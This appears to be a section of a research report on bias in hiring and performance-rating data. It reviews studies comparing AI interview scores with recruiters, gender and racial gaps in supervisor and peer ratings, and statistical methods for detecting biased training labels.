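Aspiring Minds provided the interviews and employed two of the researchers, and the machine scores came from a simplified experimental version of its product.

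### An AI tool that scored women higher than recruiters did

A model trained on ratings can treat women and minorities better than human interviewers do. Avery and colleagues found this for a widely used commercial tool. In 2024 they advertised real jobs for programmers, web designers and content creators in the US. The tool and four recruiters scored the same 1,019 interviews using the same criteria.

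The table gives average scores in standard deviations from the mean. "Minority" refers to groups underrepresented in the technology industry, mainly Black and Hispanic applicants.

| | AI tool | Recruiters |
|---|---|---|
| Women's average score | +0.14 | −0.05 |
| Men's average score | −0.10 | +0.05 |
| Minority applicants' average score | +0.12 | −0.09 |
| White and Asian applicants' average score | −0.06 | +0.06 |
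| Women in the top 25% | 52% | 37% |
| Minority applicants in the top 25% | 37% | 30% |

Women made up 41% of these applicants and minority applicants made up 32%. The researchers also report a larger contrast for the top 10%, but so many of the recruiters' scores tied that their top 10% and top 25% were the same people.

About a year later, the researchers looked up the applicants on LinkedIn and found around 80% of them. An applicant whose AI score was one standard deviation higher was 7.2 percentage points more likely to have a new job or role, compared with 3.9 points for the recruiters' score. Among people who had been unemployed, the figures for finding work were 7.9 and 1.2 points. Only the AI score predicted who held a senior job title.

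This is much better evidence than a comparison with more ratings, but the AI score explained only 2% of the variation in who had a new job. In an analysis that included both scores, the difference between them was only weakly significant.

The tool learned from human ratings too. The vendor had two or three trained experts score each interview answer on scales from "novice" to "expert" for qualities such as communication and adaptability. The training drew on about 125,000 interview evaluations. The tool uses only the transcript. RoBERTa, a language model, converts the text into numbers, and a simple regression uses these numbers and a record of which words occur to predict the experts' ratings.

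The tool may have disagreed with the recruiters because it was trained on other people's ratings. The vendor's experts met regularly to keep their scoring consistent, and they may have judged women and minorities more favourably than these four recruiters did. Another possible reason is that the tool uses only transcripts, while the recruiters saw applicants, heard them, or both. Even if the experts reacted to an applicant's appearance, the model can learn this reaction only as far as the transcript predicts it. In the mock interviews, words revealed less about gender than voices did. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because it did not test the experts' ratings.

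The tool was also more consistent than the recruiters. It predicts the average score that several experts would give, whereas most applicants were scored by only one recruiter. Recruiters' scores for the same applicant correlated at 0.66. If these disagreements were the only problem, removing them would raise the recruiters' figure for new jobs from 3.9 to about 4.8 points (3.9 divided by the square root of 0.66), still below the tool's 7.2. Errors that the recruiters shared, such as anchoring, could explain some of the remaining gap.

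These results don't show which scores were fairer, because the tool might have corrected a bias against women or added one in their favour. To find out, we would need to know whether men and women with the same score go on to do equally well. The researchers found no significant difference by gender or race in how well the AI score predicted new jobs, but for gender the margin of error was about as large as the effect.

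A new job is also a proxy. Other employers decide who gets one, often after an interview, so the score may partly predict who interviews well elsewhere. If those employers discriminate against women, women's records will understate their ability. People also change jobs for reasons unrelated to skill. The experiment shows that a model trained on ratings can predict careers better than professional recruiters, but it did not measure job performance.

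### Learning from inconsistent recruiters

A model can also improve on the people who produced its data when it is trained to predict what happened after their decisions. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) studies a large company that trained a model on past applications for software engineering jobs to predict which applicants would pass its interviews. In an experiment, the model overrode the human résumé screeners in randomly chosen cases.

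Applicants only the model would have invited were 14% more likely to pass the interview and receive an offer than those the model and the screeners both chose. The interviewers did not know who had selected each applicant. Once hired, the applicants the model chose were also more productive, by 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations. They included more women, more members of racial minorities and more graduates of less prestigious universities.

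Cowgill explains this with a model of a biased but inconsistent recruiter. The recruiter chooses between two types of applicant, and the better type (type 1) has a higher chance of passing the interview (p₁ > p₀). The recruiter earns a reward r if the chosen applicant passes, but gets a personal benefit b from choosing type 0. Mood, weather and other accidents add a random amount η in favour of type 1. The recruiter chooses type 1 if

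r·p₁ + η > r·p₀ + b

A recruiter's bias can outweigh the difference in quality between candidates, but sometimes chance leads the recruiter to select someone they would normally reject. Each of these selections provides evidence about the kind of people the recruiter usually turns down.

Suppose 50% of type 1 applicants and 30% of type 0 applicants would pass the interview (invented numbers). As in Cowgill's model, the company records a "no" for everybody it does not interview. If the recruiter picks type 1 in 16% of choices between the two types, the recorded success rates are 8% for type 1 and 25% for type 0, and a model trained on these records will reproduce the bias. If the recruiter is erratic enough to pick type 1 40% of the time, the rates are 20% and 18%, and the model will rank type 1 higher. In this example, the model ranks type 0 higher whenever the recruiter picks type 1 less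 than 37.5% of the time.

This kind of inconsistency would not repair biased interview ratings. In the résumé data, chance determines whose outcomes the company sees. When raters score every interview, no outcomes are hidden, and the model learns the raters' shared error whether or not they are consistent. The company's label was also an interviewer's decision, so it too could have been biased. The later productivity figures are therefore stronger evidence that the model chose well, although they come from one company and one type of job.

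Cowgill also found that the model's weights were a poor guide to its effects. A model may give inexperience a negative weight and still help inexperienced applicants if human screeners penalise inexperience more heavily.

### Scores without a hiring label

The vendor's tool in the 2024 experiment uses a language model to represent answers, but it is still trained to predict expert ratings, which someone could examine for bias. A general-purpose language model can score a résumé without any training on hiring outcomes, so researchers have no hiring label to check and must test the scores directly.

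VoxDev's *AI in hiring* describes a large randomised experiment of this kind. Leading models favoured women and disadvantaged Black men even when applicants had identical qualifications. Keeping qualifications equal let the researchers detect the bias without measuring anyone's true ability.

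## Supervisor and colleague assessments as measures of performance

An interview score is useful to an employer only if the people who score well go on to do the job well. To check this, the employer needs a measure of job performance, which for many jobs is a supervisor's rating. Employers can also use these ratings to train selection models.

### The criterion problem

Ratings are popular for practical reasons. A supervisor has months to watch someone work, compared with perhaps an hour for an interviewer. Many companies already hold annual reviews, so the data cost nothing extra, and ratings are available even for jobs without countable output, such as running a team.

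Employers also use ratings to justify selection tests. In a criterion-related validity study, they compare people's test scores with a criterion, such as training grades, supervisor ratings or a test of job knowledge. According to the National Academies, such studies have long been central to the case for selection tests in both civilian and military work. *E pluribus unum* (2024), a commentary on this research, criticizes recent reviews for treating supervisor ratings as the only criterion. It argues that supervisors see only part of what employees do, even though their ratings seem like an independent judgment. It also cites statistical models in which mental ability affects ratings only through job knowledge and task performance. A rating therefore reflects ability less directly than a work sample, a test in which people carry out part of the job.

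Psychologists call the difficulty of finding a good measure of performance "the criterion problem", and Austin and Villanova (1992) trace its history back to 1917 in *The Criterion Problem*. People differ in many aspects of how they do a job, and a single number has to combine them. SIOP adds that a selection test can improve results in one part of an organisation and harm another. In 1957 the psychologist Robert Wherry said of the field, "We don't know what we are doing, but we are doing it very carefully". The National Academies' *Performance Assessment for the Workplace, Volume II* (1991) quotes the remark as still apt.

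Researchers even use ratings to decide whether a test is biased. As Rotundo and Sackett (1999) explain in *Effect of rater race on conclusions regarding differential prediction*, researchers usually fit a line that predicts performance from test scores in each racial group, then compare the lines. This check assumes that the performance measure, usually a supervisor's rating, is sound.

Suppose a test understates the ability of group B by 0.3 points, and supervisors also rate group B 0.3 points too low. The regression lines for the two groups then coincide, and the test passes the check for bias. If the test is accurate and only the supervisors are biased, group B's line is 0.3 points lower, and the check wrongly suggests that the test favours group B.

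### Performance and potential at a retail chain

Some employers ask supervisors to rate both an employee's past performance and their potential to advance. Benson, Li and Shue (2025), in *"Potential" and the Gender Promotion Gap*, compared these ratings for 29,809 management-track employees of a large American retail chain between 2011 and 2015.

A 2022 working paper by the same researchers describes the nine-box grid the chain used, which combines three levels of performance with three levels of potential. Performance ratings cover past results, such as a store's sales against its target or the stock it lost to theft. For potential ratings, supervisors predict what an employee will contribute later, perhaps in a bigger job, with little guidance on how to judge this. Employees never see their ratings. When a job opens, its manager often asks the human resources department for candidates with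 strong ratings.

The table uses figures from the appendix to the published paper. The ninth box, low performance with high potential, is missing because the company reserved it for new hires.

| Performance | Potential | Share of men | Share of women | Men promoted per year | Women promoted per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 2% | 2% | 35% | 33% |
| High | Medium | 10% | 9% | 25% | 25% |
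| High | Low | 12% | 16% | 8% | 6% |
| Medium | High | 3% | 2% | 21% | 25% |
| Medium | Medium | 23% | 19% | 17% | 15% |
| Medium | Low | 43% | 47% | 9% | 8% |
| Low | Medium | 3% | 3% | 7% | 4% |
| Low | Low | 4% | 3% | 3% | 3% |

Women had slightly higher performance ratings than men but lower potential ratings. They were a third more likely than men to be rated high on performance and low on potential, a group managers sometimes call "workhorses". Employees in this group were promoted less than half as often as colleagues with medium ratings on both scales.

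The company promoted 12.6% of men and 11.0% of women each year. To see how much of this 1.6-percentage-point gap the ratings explain, the researchers multiplied the difference in how often men and women received each rating by how much that rating raised the chance of promotion. Potential ratings accounted for 0.9 points, slightly more than half of the gap, while performance ratings narrowed it by 0.16 points.

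To test whether women's later performance justified their lower potential ratings, Benson and colleagues compared men and women who had the same current ratings on both scales. A year later, the women's performance ratings were 0.03 points higher on the three-point scale. This is small, about a third of the difference between people with medium and low potential ratings (0.09 points), but an unbiased forecast would have left no difference. The women's next potential ratings were again lower than the men's, by 0.05 points, so supervisors did not correct the forecast when women exceeded it.

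Supervisors also rated later performance, and they might have been generous to women. The best evidence against this comes from 1,062 workers who had both ratings and sales records. The women sold roughly 10% more per hour than the men, relative to targets that the company set centrally to allow for location, month and shift. They also had higher performance ratings and lower potential ratings, as in the full sample. These workers are a small and unusual part of the workforce, but the women's higher sales are hard to explain if supervisors had simply inflated their performance ratings.

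The researchers give two reasons for the gender gap in potential ratings. One is stereotyping, since people often associate leadership with men. The other is that supervisors gave higher potential ratings to people they thought might leave, and men were more likely than women to leave after the company passed them over for promotion. This perceived risk of leaving explains 12% to 14% of the gap. To that extent, supervisors' concern about losing employees contaminates the rating.

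Other research supports the stereotyping explanation. National Affairs' *Her opportunities* summarises a study of how companies choose people for "high-potential" programmes. The study combined a real talent review of 796 people with an experiment that used videos of trained actors, and found that men benefit from how people interpret passion for work. Using actors lets researchers vary one thing at a time, which they cannot do with company records.

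Gender gaps in ratings differ between employers. *Gender Differences in Performance and Development Potential and Resulting Impacts on Promotions* (2026) examined 20,199 employees of a multinational wholesaler. Men received higher ratings for both performance and potential, but the differences were small to negligible, and the ratings had a similar relationship to promotion for men and women. The gaps varied with the proportion of women in a department. A developer would have to examine the ratings at their own company, since even the direction of the performance gap differs between the wholesaler and the employer discussed above.

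### What a model would learn from each rating

Suppose the retail chain trained two models on the same features, including gender, one to predict performance ratings and the other to predict potential ratings. The first would score women about 0.03 points higher than men on average, and the second would score them about 0.08 points lower, even though the same supervisors gave both ratings in the same review.

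Removing gender from the features would not fully solve this, because other features correlate with it. According to Benson and colleagues, women held 56% of entry-level jobs in the chain's stores but only 14% of district manager jobs, so job title alone partly predicts gender.

Testing the potential model on the following year's potential ratings would make the problem worse. Women received lower potential ratings the next year than men with the same current ratings, so the developer might conclude that the current ratings were too generous to women. Testing against the next year's performance ratings would suggest that the current ratings were too harsh on women.

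The performance label is also an incomplete measure of who would make a good manager, because the next job may need different skills. In the 2022 working paper's simulation of promotions that ignored both gender and potential ratings, the promotion gap almost disappeared, but the people selected had lower predicted performance than those promoted under the existing system. Potential ratings are biased, but they contain information that performance ratings lack.

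Selection may also raise women's average performance ratings. The researchers found that women who narrowly won promotion later outperformed men who narrowly won it, which suggests that the company held women to a higher standard. If so, the women at each level are an unusually strong group, and a model trained on their performance would favour women partly because earlier promotion decisions had been biased against them. This is the "bias reversal" that Rambachan and Roth describe for police searches.

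### Racial gaps in ratings and in objective measures

In the United States, Black workers receive lower average performance ratings than white workers, and psychologists have argued for decades about why. They usually express the gap as d, the white average minus the Black average, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. *A Reexamination of Black–White Mean Differences in Work Performance* (McKay and McDaniel, 2006), the largest meta-analysis discussed here, pooled 109,974 observations from many studies and found a d of 0.27. If scores are normally distributed, a gap of that size means that about 61% of white workers score above the average Black worker.

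One test for rater bias is whether the gap is smaller on measures that don't depend on anyone's opinion, such as counts of units produced or days missed. *Study of Race Effects in Objective Indices and Subjective Evaluations of Performance*, by Ford, Kraiger and Schechtman, used 53 samples that had both kinds of measure for the same workers. *Ethnic group differences in measures of job performance*, by Roth, Huffcutt and Bobko (2003), compared the two kinds within narrower categories. The table gives the gaps as McKay and McDaniel report them, along with those from a 2002 analysis by Chung-Yan and Cronshaw.

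| Meta-analysis | Gap in ratings (d) | Gap in objective measures (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Ford and colleagues | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Chung-Yan and Cronshaw | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Roth and colleagues: quantity of work | 0.09 | 0.32 |
| Roth and colleagues: quality of work | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Roth and colleagues: job knowledge | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Roth and colleagues: absence | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| McKay and McDaniel | 0.28 | 0.22 |

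Roth and colleagues conclude that objective measures show gaps as large as ratings do, or somewhat larger. That would mean supervisors add little bias and may even understate real differences. But some comparisons rest on very little data. The objective figure for quantity of work, for example, comes from three samples totaling 774 workers.

McKay and McDaniel's overall comparison also depends on which data they include. Nearly a third of their samples come from US government studies of the General Aptitude Test Battery, a test for jobseekers. These studies show a large gap (0.40) and consist almost entirely of ratings. Without them, the gap is 0.21 for both ratings and objective measures.

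Random error also makes d smaller, because it spreads scores out without changing the difference between group averages, and ratings usually contain more of it than counts do. When McKay and McDaniel corrected for this, the gaps were 0.40 for ratings and 0.27 for objective measures, or 0.33 and 0.27 without the government studies. The correction uses assumed values for the reliability of each kind of measure, and the researchers call these values approximate. The data can therefore support either side, depending on which studies and which correction one accepts.

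Researchers can also test whether ratings follow measured performance equally closely in each group. In *The Relation of Job Knowledge, Job Performance, and Supervisory Ratings*, Kraiger and Ford pooled 25 studies and found that ratings correlated more strongly with measured work performance for Black workers than for white workers. This suggests that ratings mean different things for the two groups. However, correlations cannot reveal a uniform penalty, because if supervisors took half a point off every Black worker's rating, the correlation among Black workers would not change.

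### Raters of different races

Kraiger and Ford (1985), in *A Meta-Analysis of Ratee Race Effects in Performance Ratings*, found that workers' ratings depended partly on the rater's race, which would not happen if the ratings were accurate. White raters gave higher ratings to white workers (a correlation of 0.183 between race and rating), and Black raters gave higher ratings to Black workers (a correlation of 0.220 in the other direction). The effects were more likely in real workplaces with few Black employees than in laboratory studies.

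There were 74 studies of white raters and only 14 of Black raters. If the two sets of raters judged different people, the Black workers with Black supervisors might also really have been better at their jobs. A stronger design has a Black rater and a white rater judge the same person. If a Black manager gets 3.8 from a Black colleague and 3.5 from a white one, while a white manager gets 3.6 from both, the 0.3 difference in the Black manager's ratings can't come from the managers' overall performance. It also can't come from one rater being more generous to everyone, because the white manager's ratings would then differ too.

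This design still does not show which rater is wrong. The white colleague may be too harsh on the Black manager, or the Black colleague may be too lenient. The two may also have seen different parts of the manager's work.

Stauffer and Buckley (2005), in *The existence and nature of racial bias in supervisory ratings*, concluded that research points towards racial bias in supervisors' ratings. They re-examined the research behind many psychologists' view that these ratings are free of such bias, and judged that view mistaken.

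The racial gap in ratings also depends on which quality is rated. *Examination of Race and Sex Effects on Performance Ratings* (1989), by Pulakos, White and colleagues, covers ratings of 8,642 American soldiers in their first term. According to McKay and McDaniel's summary, white soldiers received higher ratings for technical skill and personal discipline, while Black soldiers received higher ratings for military bearing. A general dislike of Black soldiers would not produce this pattern, although stereotypes about particular qualities might. When an employer combines such ratings into one label, the weight it gives each rating therefore affects the racial gap.

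### Ratings by colleagues

Many companies also ask an employee's peers and subordinates for ratings, a practice called 360-degree review. Colleagues see things that supervisors miss, but as with interview panels, averaging their ratings does not remove prejudices they share.

The largest study in this group, *Rater-Ratee Race Effects in Developmental Performance Ratings of Managers* (1997), by Mount, Sytsma and colleagues, uses ratings from over 20,000 bosses, 50,000 peers and 40,000 subordinates. The same-person design applies to a much smaller part of the data, in which each manager had both a Black and a white rater in each of these three roles.

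*Rater-ratee race effects in performance ratings of managers* (Mount, Hazucha and colleagues, 1995), an earlier conference paper by the same team, reports that Black supervisors, peers and subordinates all gave higher ratings to Black managers. White supervisors favoured white managers, but white peers did not, and the results for white subordinates were unclear. Replacing supervisors' ratings with peers' ratings could therefore change the racial gap in a model's predictions even if the managers' work stayed the same. These ratings were for managers' own development, though, and raters may behave differently when a promotion is at stake.

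To learn which raters are wrong, researchers need a measure of performance that is independent of the raters. In *Locus of Rater-Ratee Race Effects as Influenced by Rating Source*, Mracek used walk-through performance tests, in which workers demonstrate or explain tasks from their job to an assessor. Comparing ratings with test results shows whether a low rating reflects poor work. Both supervisors and peers rated minority workers higher than their test results justified, and supervisors from the majority group did not mark minority workers down.

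Mracek's result is the most direct evidence here against the claim that raters penalise minority workers, but it assumes the test measures performance completely. A walk-through test shows whether someone can do a task, while a rating may also reflect whether they help colleagues and get on with people. In McKay and McDaniel's data, the racial gap was 0.42 on work samples but only 0.13 on ratings of helpful behaviour beyond assigned duties, and 0.07 on ratings of personality and social skills. Accurate ratings that included these qualities would look inflated next to a test that left them out. Mracek's result could therefore reflect generous raters, an incomplete test or both.

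### Unequal opportunity and the work people get

A review of British workplaces by the Institute for Employment Studies lists three possible reasons why minority ethnic staff receive lower appraisals: biased appraisal systems, biased managers and actual differences in performance. Actual differences have several possible causes, and they can still be unfair to the people with the lower scores.

McKay and McDaniel found larger performance gaps between groups on measures that correlate more strongly with cognitive test scores. They suggest that average differences in those scores may explain part of the gap, but call their discussion of causes largely speculative. Another study they cite found that the gap in ratings largely disappeared after adjusting for cognitive ability, education and experience. Neither result explains why the groups differ in education, experience or test scores, and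 unequal opportunities earlier in life could affect all three.

Opportunities at work can also differ between groups, which McKay and McDaniel call "opportunity bias". They mention Black and white police officers whose departments sent them to areas with different crime rates. An officer in a low-crime area has fewer chances to make arrests, however capable they are. The meta-analysis included studies with such differences but could not measure their effect.

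Bircan, Friebel and Stahl (2025), in *Gender Promotion Gaps in Knowledge Work*, measured the effect of assigned work directly, though for gender instead of race. They examined more than 10,000 investment projects at a financial institution and found that the choice of project team leaders was crucial to explaining why women received fewer promotions early in their careers. A supervisor there could rate every employee's record honestly and still give women lower ratings, because women were less likely than men to have led a project.

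Whether such a rating suffers from label bias depends on how the true outcome, Y*, is defined. The honest rating is accurate if Y* is what someone achieved last year, but if Y* is what they would achieve with the same assignments as everyone else, the rating is too low for people who got worse assignments. An employer choosing whom to hire or promote usually cares about the second outcome, since the new job will come with new assignments, but performance records contain only what people achieved with the assignments they had.

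### Output that depends on the manager

Objective measures avoid the supervisor's opinion, but the supervisor can still affect the work. *Discrimination as a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Glover, Pallais and Pariente, 2017) showed this with cashiers in French grocery shops. The study followed new hires on six-month trial contracts at 34 shops, according to NBER's *Managers' Bias and Workers' Job Performance* (2017).

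The researchers measured managers' bias with an implicit association test, which times how quickly people connect different groups with positive and negative ideas. Cashiers worked with different managers on different days, and the shops set schedules almost at random, so the researchers could compare the same cashier's work under more and less biased managers. They used majority-group cashiers as a check, because a manager who was simply bad at the job should have affected those cashiers too.

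On days with biased managers, minority cashiers were absent more often, spent less time at work, scanned items more slowly and took longer between customers. Majority cashiers showed no such change. Biased managers interacted less with minority cashiers, and Glover and colleagues attribute the cashiers' lower effort to this.

Minority and majority cashiers performed equally well on average across all days, but on days with unbiased managers, minority cashiers performed significantly better than majority cashiers. Someone comparing only the overall group averages would have seen no gap and had no reason to suspect the data.

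In a made-up example, majority cashiers always scan 20 items a minute, while minority cashiers scan 21 under unbiased managers and 19 under biased ones. If all cashiers work half their shifts under each kind of manager, both groups average 20, and a model trained on these averages would predict equal performance. The scan counts are accurate, but as a measure of how cashiers would perform under unbiased managers, the average is one item a minute too low for minority cashiers and correct for majority cashiers.

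The study covers one chain and one kind of job, so the size of the effect may differ greatly elsewhere. It still weakens the comparison between ratings and objective measures. In a shop where every manager was biased, the invented minority cashiers would scan 19 items a minute and the majority cashiers 20. If a supervisor rated the minority cashiers lower, the ratings would match the till records, and a meta-analysis would count that match as evidence that the ratings were fair.

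## How to detect bias in a label

Two records that agree can still share a bias, as in the French shops. Most developers have only one record, and they cannot tell from it alone whether it is biased.

### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose a developer has data on 1,000 people in each of two groups, all with the same features. The label is positive for 400 people in group A and 300 in group B. Two quite different situations could have produced these figures.

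| | Accurate label | Biased label |
|---|---|---|
| True positives in A | 400 | 400 |
| True positives in B | 300 | 400 |
| Share of true positives recorded in A | 100% | 100% |
| Share of true positives recorded in B | 100% | 75% |
| Positive labels in A | 400 | 400 |
| Positive labels in B | 300 | 300 |

The developer sees only the last two rows. With a million more people, the rates would still be 40% and 30% in both worlds, so no algorithm can distinguish the two worlds using only the features, the label and group membership. Splitting people by more features does not help, because the same ambiguity exists within each subset.

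When we compare two groups on a yes-or-no outcome, each group has three unknowns: the true rate of "yes", the chance that a true "yes" is recorded as "no", and the chance that a true "no" is recorded as "yes". The data supply only two numbers for these six unknowns, the recorded rate of "yes" in each group. Statisticians call a quantity "identified" if the data and the stated assumptions are enough to determine it, and none of these six is identified.

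Zhang, Ying and Miao (2026), in *Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness*, show what it takes to close the gap. They add an auxiliary yes-or-no variable, which raises the count to twelve unknowns and four observed numbers. Three assumptions then reduce the unknowns to four:

- People with the same other features have the same chance of a positive true outcome, whichever group they belong to.
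- Errors never favour the disadvantaged group and never harm the advantaged one.
- The auxiliary variable predicts the true outcome but has no effect on the errors.

The first assumption rules out the world with the accurate label before anyone looks at the data. Data in which the disadvantaged group had the higher rate of positive labels, for example, would contradict the assumptions. But Zhang and colleagues warn that data consistent with the assumptions do not show that they hold. *How to be fair?* (2024) works out which datasets could have come from a world where both groups have equal true rates but the labels are biased. One of its example datasets could have, and another probably could not. Here too, showing that a dataset could have come from such a world does not show that it did.

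Each of the tests below therefore adds something to the data, either new measurements or new assumptions.

### Comparing the label with a reference measure

The most direct addition is a reference measure, a second and better measurement of the true outcome. It may be too expensive to collect for everyone, but a validation subset, a small random part of the data, is often enough. The developer then fits the regression

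label = a + b × reference + c × group

where group is 0 for members of A and 1 for members of B. The coefficient c estimates the gap in the label between people with the same reference value. Adding a term for reference × group shows whether the gap widens as the true outcome rises. The 2019 health audit made this kind of comparison with cost as the label and chronic conditions as the reference measure.

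To test a model rather than its label, the developer compares the two groups' reference measures at the same model score. A gap shows that equal scores mean different things in the two groups, but the cause could be the features rather than the label.

Random error in the reference measure can create a false gap. Suppose the label is perfectly accurate, the true average is 10 in group A and 12 in group B, and random error makes up 20% of the reference measure's variance within each group. The regression will estimate c at 0.4 (20% of the difference of 2) instead of 0, because a low reading is more likely to be a mistake in the group with the higher average. In the health audit, Black patients had more conditions on average, so this effect would have made their costs look too high for their number of conditions and can't explain why they looked too low.

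The sample size needed depends on the question. *Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?* (2020) considers a true gap of 5 percentage points between two groups' true positive rates. A developer needs at least 96,000 labelled cases to have a 95% chance of estimating that gap to within one point. With samples of 50 to 200, many estimates were two or three times too large, and a fair number had the wrong sign. Detecting whether a 10-point gap exists takes far fewer cases. If the rates are near 50%, about 400 true positives in each group give an 80% chance of detecting it. True positives may be rare, though, so finding 400 can mean checking thousands of people.

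A clean subset can also help in choosing a model's threshold. In *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025), a study of mammograms, researchers added errors to one subgroup's training labels and then chose the threshold on a separate set of images. The subgroup's true positive rate fell only slightly when that set had clean labels, but it fell to 52% when the set had biased labels.

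### Expert judgements as the reference

If the labels are human judgements, the reference measure can be an expert's judgement of the same material. *Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) describes how a team at Facebook did this for posts that might break a rule against bullying. Ordinary labellers judged every post, and an expert in the written policy judged a subset.

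The obvious next step is to compare the labellers' error rates for each group's posts, but the team argues that this misleads. Most posts are easy, such as "Happy birthday!", and a group that writes more of them will have a lower false positive rate however the labellers treat its borderline posts. The team instead used signal detection theory, a model from psychology. Each post gives the labeller an impression of how bad it is, and the labeller flags it if the impression exceeds a threshold t. Impressions of harmless posts follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Impressions of bullying posts follow the same distribution shifted up by d′, which measures how easy the two kinds are to tell apart. Then

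false positive rate = 1 − Φ(t)  and  false negative rate = Φ(t − d′)

where Φ(t) is the share of a standard normal distribution below t. The two observed error rates give t and d′. Combining these with the share of posts that are bullying gives the "implied threshold", the probability of bullying at which labellers start to flag.

Suppose that 20% of group A's posts and 5% of group B's are bullying, and that labellers wrongly flag 10% of harmless posts and miss 20% of bullying posts in both groups. The implied threshold for flagging a post is then a 29% chance of bullying for group A and 8% for group B. These labels are unbiased by the definition of label bias used so far, because posts with the same true status get the same errors. But labellers would flag a post with a 15% chance of being bullying if it came from group B and not if it came from group A. A model with detailed enough features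 could learn that difference. Equal thresholds would usually produce unequal error rates when one group bullies more, so a developer has to decide which kind of equality matters.

The calculation depends on the bell-shaped curves. Bakalar and colleagues note that it gives wrong answers if posts fall into three clumps: plainly harmless, plainly bullying and ambiguous. A low d′ is also difficult to interpret, because labellers may find one group's posts hard to judge or may be careless with them. The method treats the expert as correct, but an expert can share the labellers' prejudices.

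### Following people after the decision

Later performance can serve as the reference measure. If a rating is a forecast, people with the same rating should go on to do equally well. The potential ratings at the American retail chain failed this check, because women went on to perform better than their ratings predicted. As before, random error can make ratings fail the check even if the raters are unbiased. If one group performs better on average, its members will tend to outperform others with the same noisy rating.

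Many labels record only a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a bank granted a loan. The economist Gary Becker proposed an "outcome test" for bias in such decisions. If minority borrowers repay more often than white borrowers, the bank has presumably been lending only to exceptionally good minority applicants.

This test can mislead because it compares averages, while discrimination happens at the margin, among people the decision-maker only just accepts or rejects. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) illustrates this with police searches. In the example, white drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and Black drivers have either a 1% or a 50% chance. Officers search anyone with a chance of at least 10%. Searches of white drivers then succeed 75% of the time and searches of Black drivers 50%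 of the time, which looks like prejudice against Black drivers even though officers apply the same standard to both groups.

If applicants go to managers nearly at random, researchers can sometimes observe applicants at the margin by comparing a strict manager with a lenient one who also hires everybody the strict one would have hired. The table shows invented results in which each manager sees 100 applicants from each group.

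| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Strict manager: hired, of whom succeeded | 20, 16 | 20, 18 |
| Lenient manager: hired, of whom succeeded | 30, 21 | 30, 23 |
| Success rate of all the lenient manager's hires | 70% | 77% |
| Success rate of the extra 10 hires | 50% | 50% |

The averages suggest that group B faced a higher bar. The extra hires, who are the ones near the margin, succeeded equally often.

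Without random assignment, combining two imperfect tests can help. Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, look at both how often each group gets a loan and how often its borrowers repay. Suppose group B gets fewer loans and repays more often. If the bank used one threshold for both groups, B would get fewer loans and repay less often if its applicants were riskier, or get more loans and repay more often if they were safer. Only a higher threshold for group B fits both facts.

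This reasoning holds if group B's share of applicants either rises steadily or falls steadily as the chance of repayment increases. It can fail if one group's chances vary much more than the other's. Simoiu and colleagues construct two situations with identical data, in which police search 71% of red drivers and 64% of blue drivers and find contraband on 39% and 44% of those searched. The higher search rate and lower success rate for red drivers both suggest prejudice against them. In the first situation, police are prejudiced against red drivers, because they search them when the chance of finding contraband is at least 30%, compared with 35% for blue drivers. In the second, blue drivers' chances vary more and their threshold is 25%, so the prejudice is against blue drivers.

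Gaebler and Goel checked the condition with data on loans, bar exams, reoffending and police stops, and found that it held approximately. They had to estimate each person's chances from incomplete records, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive. They then applied the combined test to 2.8 million stops by 56 Californian police agencies and found widespread discrimination against Black and Hispanic people in searches.

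All these comparisons need an unbiased later outcome. If a group faces both a higher hiring bar and harsher later ratings, the two biases can cancel out and the comparison can miss them. The same can happen with a biased selection test and biased supervisors.

### Varying the group signal at random

Researchers can use an experiment to test interviewer ratings for bias without knowing any candidate's true outcome. They prepare two versions of the same interview transcript that differ only in the candidate's name, and randomly assign raters to one version or the other. The answers are the same in both versions, so any difference in average ratings beyond chance comes from the name.

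The best-known use of this design is a 2004 study by Bertrand and Mullainathan, whose data Zhang and colleagues reanalyse. Employers received invented résumés of higher or lower quality, with randomly assigned Black-sounding or white-sounding names. Higher quality raised callbacks more when the name sounded white, a pattern that a simple comparison of averages would have missed.

An employer could run the same experiment on the people who label its training data. If ratings have a standard deviation of one point, the employer would need about 1,570 ratings of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 points. The experiment should test the raters rather than the trained model, because the models that Islev and colleagues built reacted to gender cues even when trained on unbiased labels.

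A finding of "no effect" does not rule out bias in the label. Names are easy to change in a transcript, but accents and faces are hard to change on video without changing other things. A name can also suggest social class, not only race. More importantly, the experiment detects only bias that the signal triggers in the rater. Suppose a scoring guide rewards a confident manner that the job does not need, and men display it more often. Raters who follow the guide will give identical answers the same score, so the experiment will find no effect, but the labels will still understate women's ability. The experiment will also miss unequal assignments, such as the investment projects that women were less likely to lead.

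### Comparing raters with one another

An organisation that already has several ratings of each person can learn something without an experiment. A standard model for the score that rater i gives person j is

score = θⱼ + ρᵢ + γᵢGⱼ + noise

Here θⱼ is the person's true level and ρᵢ is the rater's general generosity. Gⱼ is 1 if the person belongs to group B and 0 otherwise, so γᵢ is the extra amount the rater adds for members of B, or subtracts if γᵢ is negative.

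Whether ratings can separate bias from real differences between groups depends on who rates whom. If one rater scores only group A and another scores only group B, a difference in their averages could come from the people, the raters' generosity or prejudice. If both raters score the same people from both groups, as in the research on managers with Black and white raters, subtracting one rater's scores from the other's cancels the people's true levels and leaves only the raters' differences in generosity and in treatment of group B. Two raters who score different people can still be compared if a third rater scores some of the same people as each of them.

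The data determine only differences between the γ values. We could lower every rater's γ by 0.3 and raise the true level of every member of B by 0.3 without changing any score, so we cannot use the model to distinguish a prejudice that all raters share from a real difference in ability. Simoiu and colleagues make the same criticism of a test that compares officers of different races, because it detects no bias if the officers are similarly biased.

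Chew and colleagues' 2026 framework for human labelling extends this model by having the same person judge the same item repeatedly, to separate lasting tendencies from passing lapses. It also adds a term for how well particular annotators' interpretations match, which helps to show whether it makes sense to speak of a single true label.

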